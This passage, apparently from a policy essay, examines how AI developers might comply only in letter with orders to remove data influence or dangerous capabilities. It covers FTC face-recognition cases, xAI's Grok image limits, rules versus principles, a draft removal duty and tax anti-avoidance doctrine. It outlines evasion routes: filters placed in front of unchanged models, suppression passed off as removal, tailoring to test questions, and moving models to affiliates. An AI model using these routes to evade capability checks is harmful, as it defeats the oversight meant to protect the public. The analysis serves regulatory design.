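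Existing orders contain exemptions. Everalbum could retain material it would otherwise have had to delete "as requested by a government agency or otherwise required by law", which sensibly includes evidence for pending litigation. Read literally, however, "requested by a government agency" might also cover a request from an agency that was a customer, and Paravision sells face recognition to governments.

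The exemption's conditions make such a reading risky. The company had to describe under oath whatever it kept and name the agency or law that required keeping it. Once that requirement ended, the company had thirty days to swear that it had deleted the material. Paravision's published report doesn't mention keeping anything. A bare exemption for "research" or "internal use" would have none of these conditions.

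### Time

The simple duty has no deadline, so a developer could wait until a model was nearly obsolete before unlearning anything. Even a strict deadline runs only from the date of the order, and the developer may have used the data for years by then. The case of Clarifai, an American face recognition company, shows how long such use can last.

In September 2014, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Clarifai's chief executive emailed a founder of OkCupid, the dating site, to ask for large sets of its users' photos. The two companies did no business together, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid neither required a contract nor restricted how Clarifai could use the photos. OkCupid's privacy policy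 had promised users that it would not share their information with such a company without telling them and letting them opt out.

The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its owner, Match, then spent years concealing what had happened. When users asked, OkCupid denied having released their information to Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the agency began investigating after a 2019 *New York Times* article. The FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2026.

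The stipulated order in that settlement forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle users' data, and requires them to keep records and report to the FTC. It doesn't require anyone to delete anything. It also doesn't require a compliance programme or notices to the people affected, both of which were required by many earlier FTC privacy orders, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary. OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

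Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The charge was deception, and OkCupid had made the promise to users. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, distinguishes the certificate to the FTC, which covered the photo data, from the assurance about models, which went to Trahan. Trahan called it "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

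So Clarifai had no removal duty to avoid, and it deleted more than the settlement required of anyone. But it had received the photos more than eleven years earlier, and deleting a model doesn't return the income or customers it brought in. Nobody can say how much Clarifai gained, because it has not disclosed how long the models were in use. Its assurance about third parties also concerned the data rather than the models. The Next Web points out that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere, through licences or in later models derived from them.

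Everalbum had a new face recognition model before it had to delete its old ones. It closed the Ever app in the late summer of 2020 and released the new model that September. When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, the company said that the order "reflects a change that has already taken place" (quoted in Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*). It also said that the new model used no data from Ever users. The order required no payment.

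The business appears to have continued to do well. In March 2020, while its old models were still current, Paravision reported that it ranked first among American and European firms in several face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency (Biometric Update, *Paravision joins podium for mugshot and webcam biometric accuracy*). In July 2025, it announced that its forthcoming model was the most accurate from the Americas and Europe in NIST's latest tests (Paravision, 2025). The US Air Force became a customer in May 2020 and increased its funding for the work in 2022 (Biometric Update, *Paravision face biometrics contract with US Air Force expands*).

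One explanation is that Paravision did what the FTC wanted and built an equally good product from lawful data. Its 2022 report lists the sources as public datasets, employees who agreed in writing, and images bought from foreign suppliers that were contractually required to obtain consent. Another is that the company kept advantages that no deletion order covers, such as its engineers' experience and the customers it had won with the old models. Both are probably true to some extent, and neither is avoidance. Haislmaier and Sudentas had asked whether Everalbum could rebuild its models with properly obtained data, and nothing in the order clearly forbids it.

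Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, still saw the order as progress, because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. This is a fair point, since even a late order can at least prevent further use. If the old model had been better than its replacement, Everalbum would have lost something valuable.

### The company and the country

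A removal duty that binds "the developer" may not reach a model that belongs to another legal person. In the OkCupid case, the order bound the company that gave the photos away, but Clarifai had the models. This happened because of whom the FTC chose to sue, not because anyone had arranged it to escape an order. A developer could deliberately get the same result by transferring a model to an affiliate before an order arrived, then truthfully certifying that it no longer held the model. There seems to be no documented case of this in AI, so the inference again comes from the orphan subsidiaries.

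The Everalbum order covers some of this. It applies to the company's "successors and assigns", to its officers and agents, and to anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. The company must also tell the FTC within fourteen days about any sale, merger or new subsidiary that might affect its duties under the order. Changing its name to Paravision therefore did not affect those duties. Paravision's report disclosed a wholly owned Canadian subsidiary that does research and development for it, which is an ordinary arrangement for a technology company.

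Copies held by customers are a bigger gap. Rite Aid had to instruct outside recipients to delete their copies, but the Everalbum order has no such clause, and Paravision's account of its deletions doesn't mention customers.

A removal duty can also leave room for avoidance if it exempts products offered only in other countries. Everalbum must obtain consent before training face recognition on users' data, but not for products offered only outside the United States. That limit makes sense for an agency that protects American consumers. A mandate about weapons knowledge would be nearly useless with the same exemption, because the harm could begin in any country where the model was available.

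xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew several such lines in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok had made undressed images of women and children. Its first step, described in Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), was to put the image features behind a paywall on the social network X. Five days later, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" against editing pictures of real people, in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* noticed that the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged Grok's account or opened the Grok tab. They also differed by country, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains, because the ban on generating new images applied only where such images were illegal.

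| Date | New limit | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only subscribers could make or edit images with Grok on X | The separate Grok app, which needed no subscription |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would not edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country | Requests made through the Grok tab, which had different rules |
| 14 January | Grok would not generate images of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbids them | Generating them in other countries |

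These are all limits on access or output that did not require xAI to change the model, so the ability could remain intact while the company kept its product and subscribers.

The limits also worked poorly. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found Grok could still produce sexualised images after 14 January. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It sometimes complied even when they warned that the person in the picture had not consented. xAI replied to Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters did find that Grok's public X account was producing fewer such images than before.

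It is harder to say whether xAI gave officials what they wanted, because they wanted different things. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, which would have gone much further than any of xAI's limits. The British regulator Ofcom called the changes "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, but the European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January (Reuters reported all of these reactions). Together, these responses did not create a written removal duty that xAI could have obeyed in letter only, so the case is not proven creative compliance. A company rushing to stop a flood of abusive images might also start with its most public channel and fix the others later. That explanation was already weaker in early February, when Reuters reporters were still getting the images from the chatbot.

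## Writing the duty as a rule, a standard or a principle

A regulator could add a definition for each of these gaps, stating which checkpoints count, which filters don't, and which affiliates the order binds. Parliament relied on precise definitions of a subsidiary in 1985, and lawyers designed the orphan subsidiary to fall outside them. A regulator could instead state the duty more broadly and leave more to judgement.

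Lawyers distinguish three ways of writing a duty. A rule fixes in advance what the developer must do, such as "the model shall score no more than 30% on the listed questions". A standard leaves compliance to be judged case by case, as in "the developer shall take reasonable steps to remove the ability". A principle states a binding general aim, such as "the developer shall keep no advantage from the listed data". Most of the arguments about standards also apply to principles, because both leave part of the duty's content undecided until someone applies them.

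### The cost of deciding in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to work out what it requires, and so does the judge afterwards. It therefore matters how often people will use the law. If W is the cost of writing it, A the cost of applying it once and n the number of uses, a rule is cheaper overall when

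n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

Suppose a detailed test protocol costs £5 million to write and £200,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty costs £1 million to write and £600,000 to apply to each model. The protocol is cheaper overall if the regulator applies it to more than ten models. If new research makes it obsolete after six, the general duty would have been cheaper.

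The regulator may use the protocol many times, even though removal methods change within months and few developers train leading models. One order may cover dozens of checkpoints, compressed versions and successor models, and the regulator would use the protocol on each of them.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply, before they act, what it requires. A rich developer can pay for extensive legal advice, but lawyers can't say what a standard requires if nobody has decided that yet. This is a serious problem for models with open weights, because a court that rules after the release can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

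### Whether broad duties are less certain

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that nursing home inspectors agreed more often when they applied broad standards than when they applied precise rules. Australia had replaced its requirements with 31 broad standards, such as "the dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff". In a sample of 50 homes, an independent rater inspected each home at the same time as the government's team, and neither side discussed its findings until both had graded every standard. Their total scores for the homes had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same grade 88% of the time even on whether a home had a "homelike environment".

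Most American inspectors checked compliance with more than a thousand federal and state regulations. In a Tennessee study, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations the first cited.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspections in both countries and concluded that nobody can check a thousand rules. The American inspectors formed a general impression and then searched for a rule to cite. To one team, the food problems looked too serious to check in the time available, so it marked every dietary rule as met and left the problems for a dietician two weeks later. Having more rules gave the inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which ones to use.

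Those figures probably overstate the contrast. Inspectors can agree on a total score more easily than on each violation, and in another American study, where both teams went in together, they shared 58% of the violations cited. The Australian inspectors also had unusual help, because government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together and 93% of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on them. Nothing similar exists for capability removal, where researchers still disagree about what "unlearning" means.

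John Braithwaite set out a general theory of legal certainty in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and *Making tax law more certain*. In his theory, detailed rules work well in simple, stable areas. Where matters are complex, changing and involve large sums of money, the legislature would enact a few binding principles and add sets of rules only to show how the principles apply to common transactions. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would take precedence. The legislature would explain this beside each set of rules, because judges may otherwise go back to treating the rules as the real law.

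Capability removal fits all three conditions. The theory is appealing because each precise rule in such a field encourages schemes to get round it, which lead to more rules. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* makes the related point that beyond a certain level, extra complexity makes legal requirements less certain. But a binding principle gives some developers more certainty than others. A developer that puts a filter in front of an unchanged model and calls it removal can be fairly sure it would be found in breach, while one that has tried in good faith to remove an ability, and has got the model to within five points of the reference model, can be much less sure it would be found compliant.

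### What happened when a regulator tried it

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) moved towards principles in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes a case that shows why the regulator liked them. Five traders at Citigroup in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. The bank then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule forbade this because nobody had imagined it. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took £9.96 million in profits because the bank had breached two principles, one requiring care and diligence and the other responsible management.

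A removal duty needs that reach because a regulator can't list methods that don't exist yet. But Black also identifies seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, and each could plausibly arise under a removal duty.

| Paradox | The difficulty | A possible case under a removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General words make the aim clearer to some readers and harder to pin down for others, especially lawyers | Engineers understand "remaining influence" while lawyers argue about it |
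| Communication | A principle can express a purpose and still fail to get it across | The regulator and the developer mean different things by "unlearn" |
| Compliance | Firms that are free to choose a method may play safe, because they don't know what the regulator will accept | A developer strips out useful chemistry as a precaution |
| Enforcement | Regulators have more freedom too, but may use it timidly without political support | The regulator keeps accepting whatever test it accepted last time |
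| Internal management | Compliance staff get more scope, which overloads them unless they are already strong | A small developer has nobody able to judge whether a skill survives |
| Ethics | Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but firms also have to treat compliance as a risk to manage | Staff weigh the chance of detection against the value of the skill |
| Trust | Principles can build trust but don't work without it | The regulator depends on reports from a developer that earns more by removing less |

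Trust is the hardest of these for capability removal. Black argues that principles can't survive if the regulator punishes every firm that misjudges what they require, because firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. But a lenient regulator may excuse a developer that never tried to comply in good faith. Black reports a view that negotiation over principles suits firms that are well informed and well intentioned, while clear rules work better for firms that are neither. A creative complier is well informed but badly intentioned, so it fits neither description.

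Black recommends using both, with detailed rules supporting the principles in some areas and principles covering the gaps between rules. After the financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering" but that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

### Starting with principles for frontier AI

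For the most capable AI systems, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The paper says the law should probably become more rule-based as everyone learns what works.

One of their examples shows the danger of starting with a specific rule. It would require developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In a removal mandate, that rule would require developers to suppress a capability rather than remove it.

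Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions and accept that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. Most of these assumptions hold for capability removal. The risks are changing and poorly understood, the safety methods are immature, developers know their own models best, their interests differ from the public's, and regulators lack information and expertise.

The other two assumptions are doubtful. One is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. With removal, judging adequacy is the hard part, since a model can pass tests of its internal signals and still relearn most of what it lost. The other is that developers can cope with uncertainty. This is reasonable for the few rich companies at the frontier, but a removal order could also reach a start-up that has fine-tuned somebody else's model.

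These doubts are a reason to write some precise tests from the beginning, but not to rely on them alone, because a regulator that struggles to judge a removal method will find it just as hard to write a test that can't be evaded.

### The accounting standard that regulators hardly used

The best evidence against relying on principles comes from British accounting. After the orphan subsidiaries, the Accounting Standards Board wrote FRS5, a standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. McBarnet recounts that it took nine years and four drafts because critics kept objecting that it was vague, uncertain and impractical. Companies also demanded guidance on particular cases. The Board supplied detailed examples, and some readers began to treat those as new rules to work around.

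A separate body, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, enforced the standards from 1991. Its power was even broader because company law required accounts to give "a true and fair view" and required directors to depart from any specific rule that prevented this. If the panel won in court, a judge could order directors to pay personally for correcting the accounts. The panel announced that it would use its power against companies that complied only technically.

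By 2001 it had never done so, and it had used FRS5 only once, against a small company. It had even tended to make companies follow specific rules despite strong opinion that the result was not true and fair. Some companies satisfied both requirements on paper by putting the true picture in the notes to the accounts and the literal figures in the accounts themselves, which are the figures banks and analysts use. A developer could do much the same by certifying a low test score on the first page and disclosing in an appendix that the ability returns after a little training.

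Perhaps the panel rarely acted because the threat was enough. McBarnet considers this and doubts it, since other observers could still point to plenty of aggressive accounting. The regulators had several reasons to hold back:

- A court might rule against them and encourage everyone else to try the same scheme. One accounting regulator told McBarnet that "a daft judge can kill a standard".
- A company that won might demand compensation for its damaged reputation and lost share value.
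- The panel's own chairman thought its powers "draconian", and the panel hesitated to override something that Parliament had written into the law.
- An untested power can frighten firms more than one whose limits a court has exposed.

That last reason holds only for a while. If a regulator never uses a power, firms conclude that the regulator doubts the power, and they treat each scheme it doesn't challenge as approved.

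An AI regulator would be under at least as much pressure. It would have few cases, each against a company with excellent lawyers and a very valuable product, so a single defeat could discredit the whole duty. But having few firms to oversee would also help, because the regulator could question each one closely instead of waiting for published accounts. The accounting record ends in 2001 and covers only one country, but it is a good reason not to rest the entire duty on a principle that works only if an official is brave enough to invoke it.

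### The objection that firms must know what the law requires

A developer might object that it can't obey "remove all material influence" without knowing how much influence is material. The objection has merit even from a company that would exploit a clearer answer, because the duty also binds companies that wouldn't. The British judge Sales (2025) observes that Parliament can generally make strict laws whose application is fairly certain, though it sometimes chooses open standards such as reasonableness.

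Detailed law can fail the same test. Crawford, in *The problem of complex legislation*, starts from the old idea that people should be able to know the law, and points out that many countries now have so much complicated legislation that few people do. A removal order with 300 definitions might be unreadable in practice, even if it is certain in theory.

A removal order also differs from a general statute because it names one company, which can ask the regulator what the order means before acting. The fair way to meet the objection is therefore to give the developer notice. The order should publish the tests the developer must pass, state its purpose clearly enough to guide cases the tests miss, and apply new tests only to what the developer does after they take effect.

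### A draft duty

The draft below combines the three forms. A data mandate and a hazard mandate need different wording in clauses 1, 2 and 4.

1. Purpose
   - Data mandate: This order takes back the advantage that the developer gained from the listed data.
   - Hazard mandate: This order prevents the developer's models from giving useful help with [the named activity]. If the developer cannot achieve this and also preserve a model's other abilities, this purpose comes first.
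2. Remaining influence
   - Data mandate: No covered model may keep a material advantage, including a derived capability, that a reference model would lack. The listed data includes any copy, translation or summary that a reasonable search of the training data would find.
   - Hazard mandate: No covered model may be able to give useful help with [the named activity], whatever data the ability came from, either as supplied or after attempts to restore the ability within the budget set in the schedule.
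   - Both: Suppression alone does not satisfy this clause.
3. Minimum tests: The developer must not supply or use a covered model that fails any test in the schedule. Passing every test does not prove compliance with clause 2, which prevails over the schedule.
4. Covered models
   - Data mandate: The order covers every model developed in whole or in part with the listed data, and every successor model, including checkpoints and compressed copies.
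   - Hazard mandate: The order covers every model, whatever its origin.
   - Both: The order applies to models held by the developer or any company under its control. The developer may keep one secured copy of the original model, solely for testing under this order.
5. Revision: The regulator must revise the schedule within twelve months, and every twelve months after that, giving sixty days' notice. New tests apply to existing models from the day they take effect, but not to earlier conduct. The old tests apply until then.

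Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, explain why clause 3 is not enough on its own. Copyright law requires a judgement in context, such as whether two works are substantially similar, while developers work to numerical scores. A model can reproduce less text word for word and still copy a plot or a character. The same gap exists between a multiple-choice score and "useful help". A developer that put CAP's written instructions in front of an unchanged model might pass clause 3 but would fail clause 2.

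The purpose clause settles in advance what a developer must do if it can't remove a dangerous ability without ruining the model. Under the hazard version, the developer must accept the damage or stop supplying and using the model. Harmless users such as toxicologists may lose the most, because existing removal methods often damage related knowledge. A regulator can limit that loss by naming the activity narrowly, for example "producing and releasing a biological weapon" instead of "biology". The developer could also supply some of the lost knowledge separately to vetted users.

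The data version lets a model keep any skill that a reference model would also have, but users lose access to even harmless skills that came from the listed data, such as better mathematics learned from unlawfully copied solutions.

"Material", "useful" and "reasonable" will all cause arguments. A fixed number in clause 2 would avoid some of them, but the developer would then know exactly how much of the capability it could keep. The numbers belong in the schedule, where the regulator can change them each year without reopening the duty. FRS5 took nine years to draft, and removal methods would go through many generations in that time. But annual revision is expensive and gives developers a regular chance to lobby for easier tests.

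The two versions cover different models because they address different wrongs. An advantage from stolen data passes from one model to the next, so clause 4 applies to each model's successors. A dangerous ability can also appear in a model that the developer trains from scratch, and a hazard order limited to successor models would not cover it. Neither version binds a competitor not named in the order, which only a general law could do.

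Small developers would find the duty much harder to meet. Training a reference model may cost more than the company is worth, and a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over far more sales. For a data mandate, the regulator could accept a cheaper substitute for the reference model, if the regulator chose it, or the developer could delete its own model. For a hazard mandate, the regulator could pay for the tests but shouldn't relax them, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

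### The case for a true safe harbour

A safe harbour would reverse the second sentence of clause 3, so a developer that passed the listed tests would have complied, whatever anyone discovered later. Scharrenberg and Sun argue for a similar approach in copyright. They think safe harbours should be informed by certified limits on what remains after unlearning and by the results of adversarial tests, because courts otherwise demand a certainty that no developer can offer. They also warn that a developer can meet current benchmarks and still fall short of future legal requirements.

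The case for a rule is stronger than critics of creative compliance tend to allow. Developers would know when they had finished and could justify spending money on removal. Small companies could comply without paying for legal advice on what "material" means. Developers would also have less reason to remove useful knowledge as a precaution, which Black's compliance paradox predicts. A developer that discovered a new way to recover an ability could report it without admitting a breach.

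A safe harbour, however, makes passing the test the developer's entire duty. The developer would get full legal protection for a method that worked only on the listed questions, and would have no reason to look for what those questions missed. Precise targets are as easy to exploit as precise rules. Black gives the example of British hospitals that manipulated their performance figures.

The FSA tried something in between by confirming guidance written by an industry body. A firm that followed the guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, although this was not formally a safe harbour. The FSA promised not to use the guidance as a "sword" against firms that chose another route.

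A removal order could include the shield but limit it to penalties for past conduct. A developer would pay no fine for a problem exposed by a later test if it had passed the current tests, told the regulator everything it knew about the model's remaining abilities, and not tailored its method to the test questions. It would still have to repair or withdraw the model. This keeps most of the encouragement to report honestly without leaving the public exposed to the problem.

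For a data mandate, a regulator could reasonably go further and grant a true safe harbour after a few years, because at worst a company would keep some undeserved profit. A mistake under a hazard mandate could kill people, and the developer can repair or withdraw a model only while it controls the weights. The regulator should therefore set a much larger recovery budget in the schedule for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish than for one that stays on the developer's servers.

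## General anti-avoidance rules and how one would work for AI models

The draft duty still depends on definitions, such as "successor model" and "company under its control", and a company that wanted to comply in letter only would look for an arrangement just outside them. Tax authorities have faced the same problem since at least the 1930s. Their broadest answer is a general anti-avoidance rule, which cancels the benefit of arrangements that obey a law's specific provisions but abuse its purpose. Britain and Canada have enacted such rules. The United States has a similar doctrine, which judges developed and Congress later wrote into the tax code.

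### The Ramsay case

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 when it sold its farm. It then bought a ready-made scheme that would produce a loss of about the same size, to set against the gain. The House of Lords' judgment in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981) describes the scheme, which took about two weeks in early 1973.

1. Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a new company, Caithmead, and made it two loans of £218,750 each at 11% interest. A finance house provided the money for the loans.
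2. The terms let Ramsay raise the interest rate on one loan, once, if it cut the rate on the other by the same amount. A week later it raised the second loan to 22% and cut the first to zero.
3. The second loan was now worth far more, and Ramsay sold it for £391,481. This produced a gain of £172,731, which Ramsay's advisers thought was exempt because the law did not tax gains on ordinary debts.
4. The second loan passed to a subsidiary of Caithmead, at a cost that left Caithmead's shares nearly worthless. Caithmead went into liquidation and repaid the first loan in full. Ramsay sold the shares for £9,387 and claimed a loss of £175,647.

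The gain and the loss differed by only £2,916. Ramsay wanted the tax office to count the loss and ignore the gain. The promoters had told their customers in writing that the scheme had "no commercial justification".

Lord Wilberforce, who gave the main judgment, accepted most of what the Duke of Westminster's case had established, including that a court can't look behind a genuine document for some underlying substance. All of Ramsay's documents were genuine, but a court did not have to read each one "in blinkers". If the parties meant several steps to work together, the court could consider what the whole series had done. No contract obliged anyone to finish Ramsay's scheme, but the court could still treat the steps as a whole because everyone expected them all to be carried out.

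Taken as a whole, the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss. Parliament had taxed gains after subtracting losses, but it had not meant to include a loss that another step was always going to cancel. Ramsay's lawyers argued that closing the gap was a job for Parliament. Lord Wilberforce replied that when avoidance techniques improve, "the courts are not obliged to stand still". The company would have lost anyway, because the judges also decided that the gain on the second loan was taxable on an ordinary reading of the statute.

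Tax advisers then studied the judgment for features they could change. According to McBarnet, the judges had remarked that the transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Later schemes took longer, included gaps and contingencies to make the ending look less certain, and came with a business purpose. One adviser mentioned the "careful minuting" that put this purpose on record. An AI developer could document a business purpose even more easily, since it can truthfully record that a smaller successor model costs less to run.

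The wording of each statute also limits the Ramsay approach. In the House of Lords case *MacNiven (Inspector of Taxes) v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), the tax authority lost because the statute required only that the company had paid the interest it owed. The payment discharged the debt, so its commercial purpose did not matter. Lord Nicholls added that Ramsay had not created a new legal principle, and that judges were simply working out what a transaction was and applying the statute to it.

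Interpretation of this kind can also be unpredictable. Before Ramsay, the House of Lords upheld a self-cancelling scheme built on annuity payments, but in 1993 it refused to follow that decision in a case about a similar scheme. Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf* reports that Supreme Court judges still disagreed in 2025 about when and how the Ramsay approach applies.

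### The tests in the United States, Britain and Canada

The American doctrine goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a Supreme Court case of 1935. Congress put it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. As Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, set out the text, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

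- It "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it, again apart from those effects.

A series of transactions can count as one. The test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and courts must decide relevance "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been enacted". Congress did not describe how courts had been deciding it.

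Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the *Finance Act 2013*, applies to arrangements if it would be reasonable to conclude that obtaining a tax advantage was their main purpose, or one of their main purposes. Such arrangements are abusive if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. The Act lists three things to consider: whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangements are meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

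Under what lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could take the opposite view. If so, the taxpayer keeps the advantage. The test therefore applies only to the most blatant schemes.

The tax authority, HMRC, generally has to put the case to an advisory panel before it can use the rule. The panel's members are "completely independent of HMRC", according to HMRC's guidance (2018). A court must take account of the panel's opinion and of any HMRC guidance the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted, but it can disagree with both.

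Canada tightened its older rule through the *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024). Previously, a transaction was safe if the taxpayer had undertaken it "primarily" for genuine non-tax purposes. Now the rule can apply if a tax benefit was "one of the main purposes", as Doane Grant Thornton's *Significant changes to GAAR* explains. The authorities must also show that the transaction misuses or abuses the law. Under a new test quoted in Doane Grant Thornton's *What does Bill C-59 mean for you or your business?*, a transaction being "significantly lacking in economic substance" tends to indicate misuse or abuse.

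| | United States | Britain | Canada since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fails without a substantial non-tax purpose | Tax advantage was a main purpose | Tax benefit was a main purpose |
| What else matters | Also fails without a meaningful change in economic position; the doctrine must be "relevant" | No reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable | Misuse or abuse of the law, which a lack of economic substance tends to indicate |
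| Who decides | The tax authority, then the courts | The tax authority after a panel's opinion, then the courts | The tax authority, then the courts |
| What follows | The taxpayer loses the tax benefit | "Just and reasonable" adjustments to the tax | The taxpayer loses the tax benefit |

The United States, Britain and Canada can all add a penalty. Their rules differ most in how they treat a recorded business purpose. An American taxpayer with a substantial business purpose can still lose if its economic position did not change. In Britain and Canada, the rule can apply even if saving tax was only one of the main purposes, so recording a commercial purpose in the minutes doesn't help much.

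### A loophole that lasted one year

The best recent example of the American doctrine is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, planned to sell its stake in a Belgian subsidiary to its own British parent and faced a taxable gain of $2.4 billion. It found a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform that let a company escape tax on a foreign subsidiary's profits if it no longer owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year, yet still use those profits to claim a deduction.

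Liberty Global therefore created $4.8 billion of earnings on the subsidiary's books in three steps between related companies. The fourth step was the sale. The plan took four days in December 2018, and the company later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

For the appeal, the government did not dispute that every step fitted the wording of the tax code. Liberty Global had admitted that the first three steps did not change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued that the doctrine did not apply because the steps were basic business transactions, such as forming a company. The court judged the four steps together and ignored the first three, so Liberty Global lost the deduction. It reasoned that if a few ordinary transactions could protect a scheme, advisers would always include some. This matters for AI because saving checkpoints, distilling a model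 and licensing it are ordinary things for a developer to do.

The case also shows why it is useful to have a general rule in case a specific one fails. The Treasury had spotted the mismatch and issued a regulation to fix it, but the trial court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The scheme still failed under the general doctrine.

Judge Eid dissented, arguing that Congress must have meant something by "relevant" and that the majority had given the government "a blank check". In August, the Tenth Circuit voted against rehearing the case, with three judges in favour. In a second dissent, Eid cited *Patel*, a 2025 case in which the US Tax Court treated relevance as a separate question. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority and calls the steps "farcical". The taxpayers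 lost in *Patel* too, so the disagreement over relevance may matter more for borderline schemes than for blatant ones.

A general rule can't override a benefit that the legislature meant to give, so the government has lost when lawmakers had deliberately allowed transactions with no economic substance. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), another appeals court refused to look past the form of a special type of export company, because Congress had created it for such transactions. The Tenth Circuit accepted that decision and an earlier one, *Horn*, as correct.

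Court victories don't measure how much avoidance these rules prevent, because nobody counts the schemes that advisers abandon. Officials' caution has also limited the rules. McBarnet reports that after Ramsay, British tax inspectors needed head office's permission to rely on the case, and that the Australian tax office had bad experiences with how judges treated its general rule. The American tax authority was similarly restrained for years after 2010. Preng and colleagues date its more aggressive approach to 2022, and Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) reports that observers expect the ruling to give it more freedom to act.

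### From tax benefits to retained influence

The equivalent of the tax benefit is what the developer keeps, which is the training influence under a data mandate and the dangerous ability under a hazard mandate. The arrangement is all the technical and corporate steps, from fine-tuning a model to selling a subsidiary. It is compared with the purpose stated in clause 1 of the draft duty.

The first American condition applies well to AI models. A regulator can ask whether the steps, taken together, changed the developer's position in a meaningful way apart from earning it a certificate. A developer that copies a model's skills into another model and then deletes the original still has much the same product, so little has changed except that it now has a certificate.

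A removal mandate is easier to apply than a tax code in one respect, because its drafters can state its aim in a sentence. The American judges had to infer what Congress intended from the structure of a long and technical reform. But the analogy with tax law fails in three ways.

The most serious problem is measurement. Everyone in the Liberty Global case knew the size of the deduction, whereas retained influence has to be estimated. Suppose a treated model scores 50% on a test, and three reference models trained in the same way score 42%, 45% and 48%. The retained advantage could be anywhere from two to eight points, and the developer and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it is material.

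The remedy is also harder for AI models than for tax. A court can ignore steps in a tax scheme and calculate the tax without them. If a regulator ignores a developer's refusal training when judging compliance, the model itself doesn't change, so the regulator has to order someone to retrain, withdraw or delete it.

Finally, a test based on purpose would catch too little. Ramsay's loans had no use except to avoid tax, but almost every step a developer might take to avoid a removal order also has a real technical or commercial use. A rule that exempted developers who proved such a use would rarely apply.

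### A digital precedent

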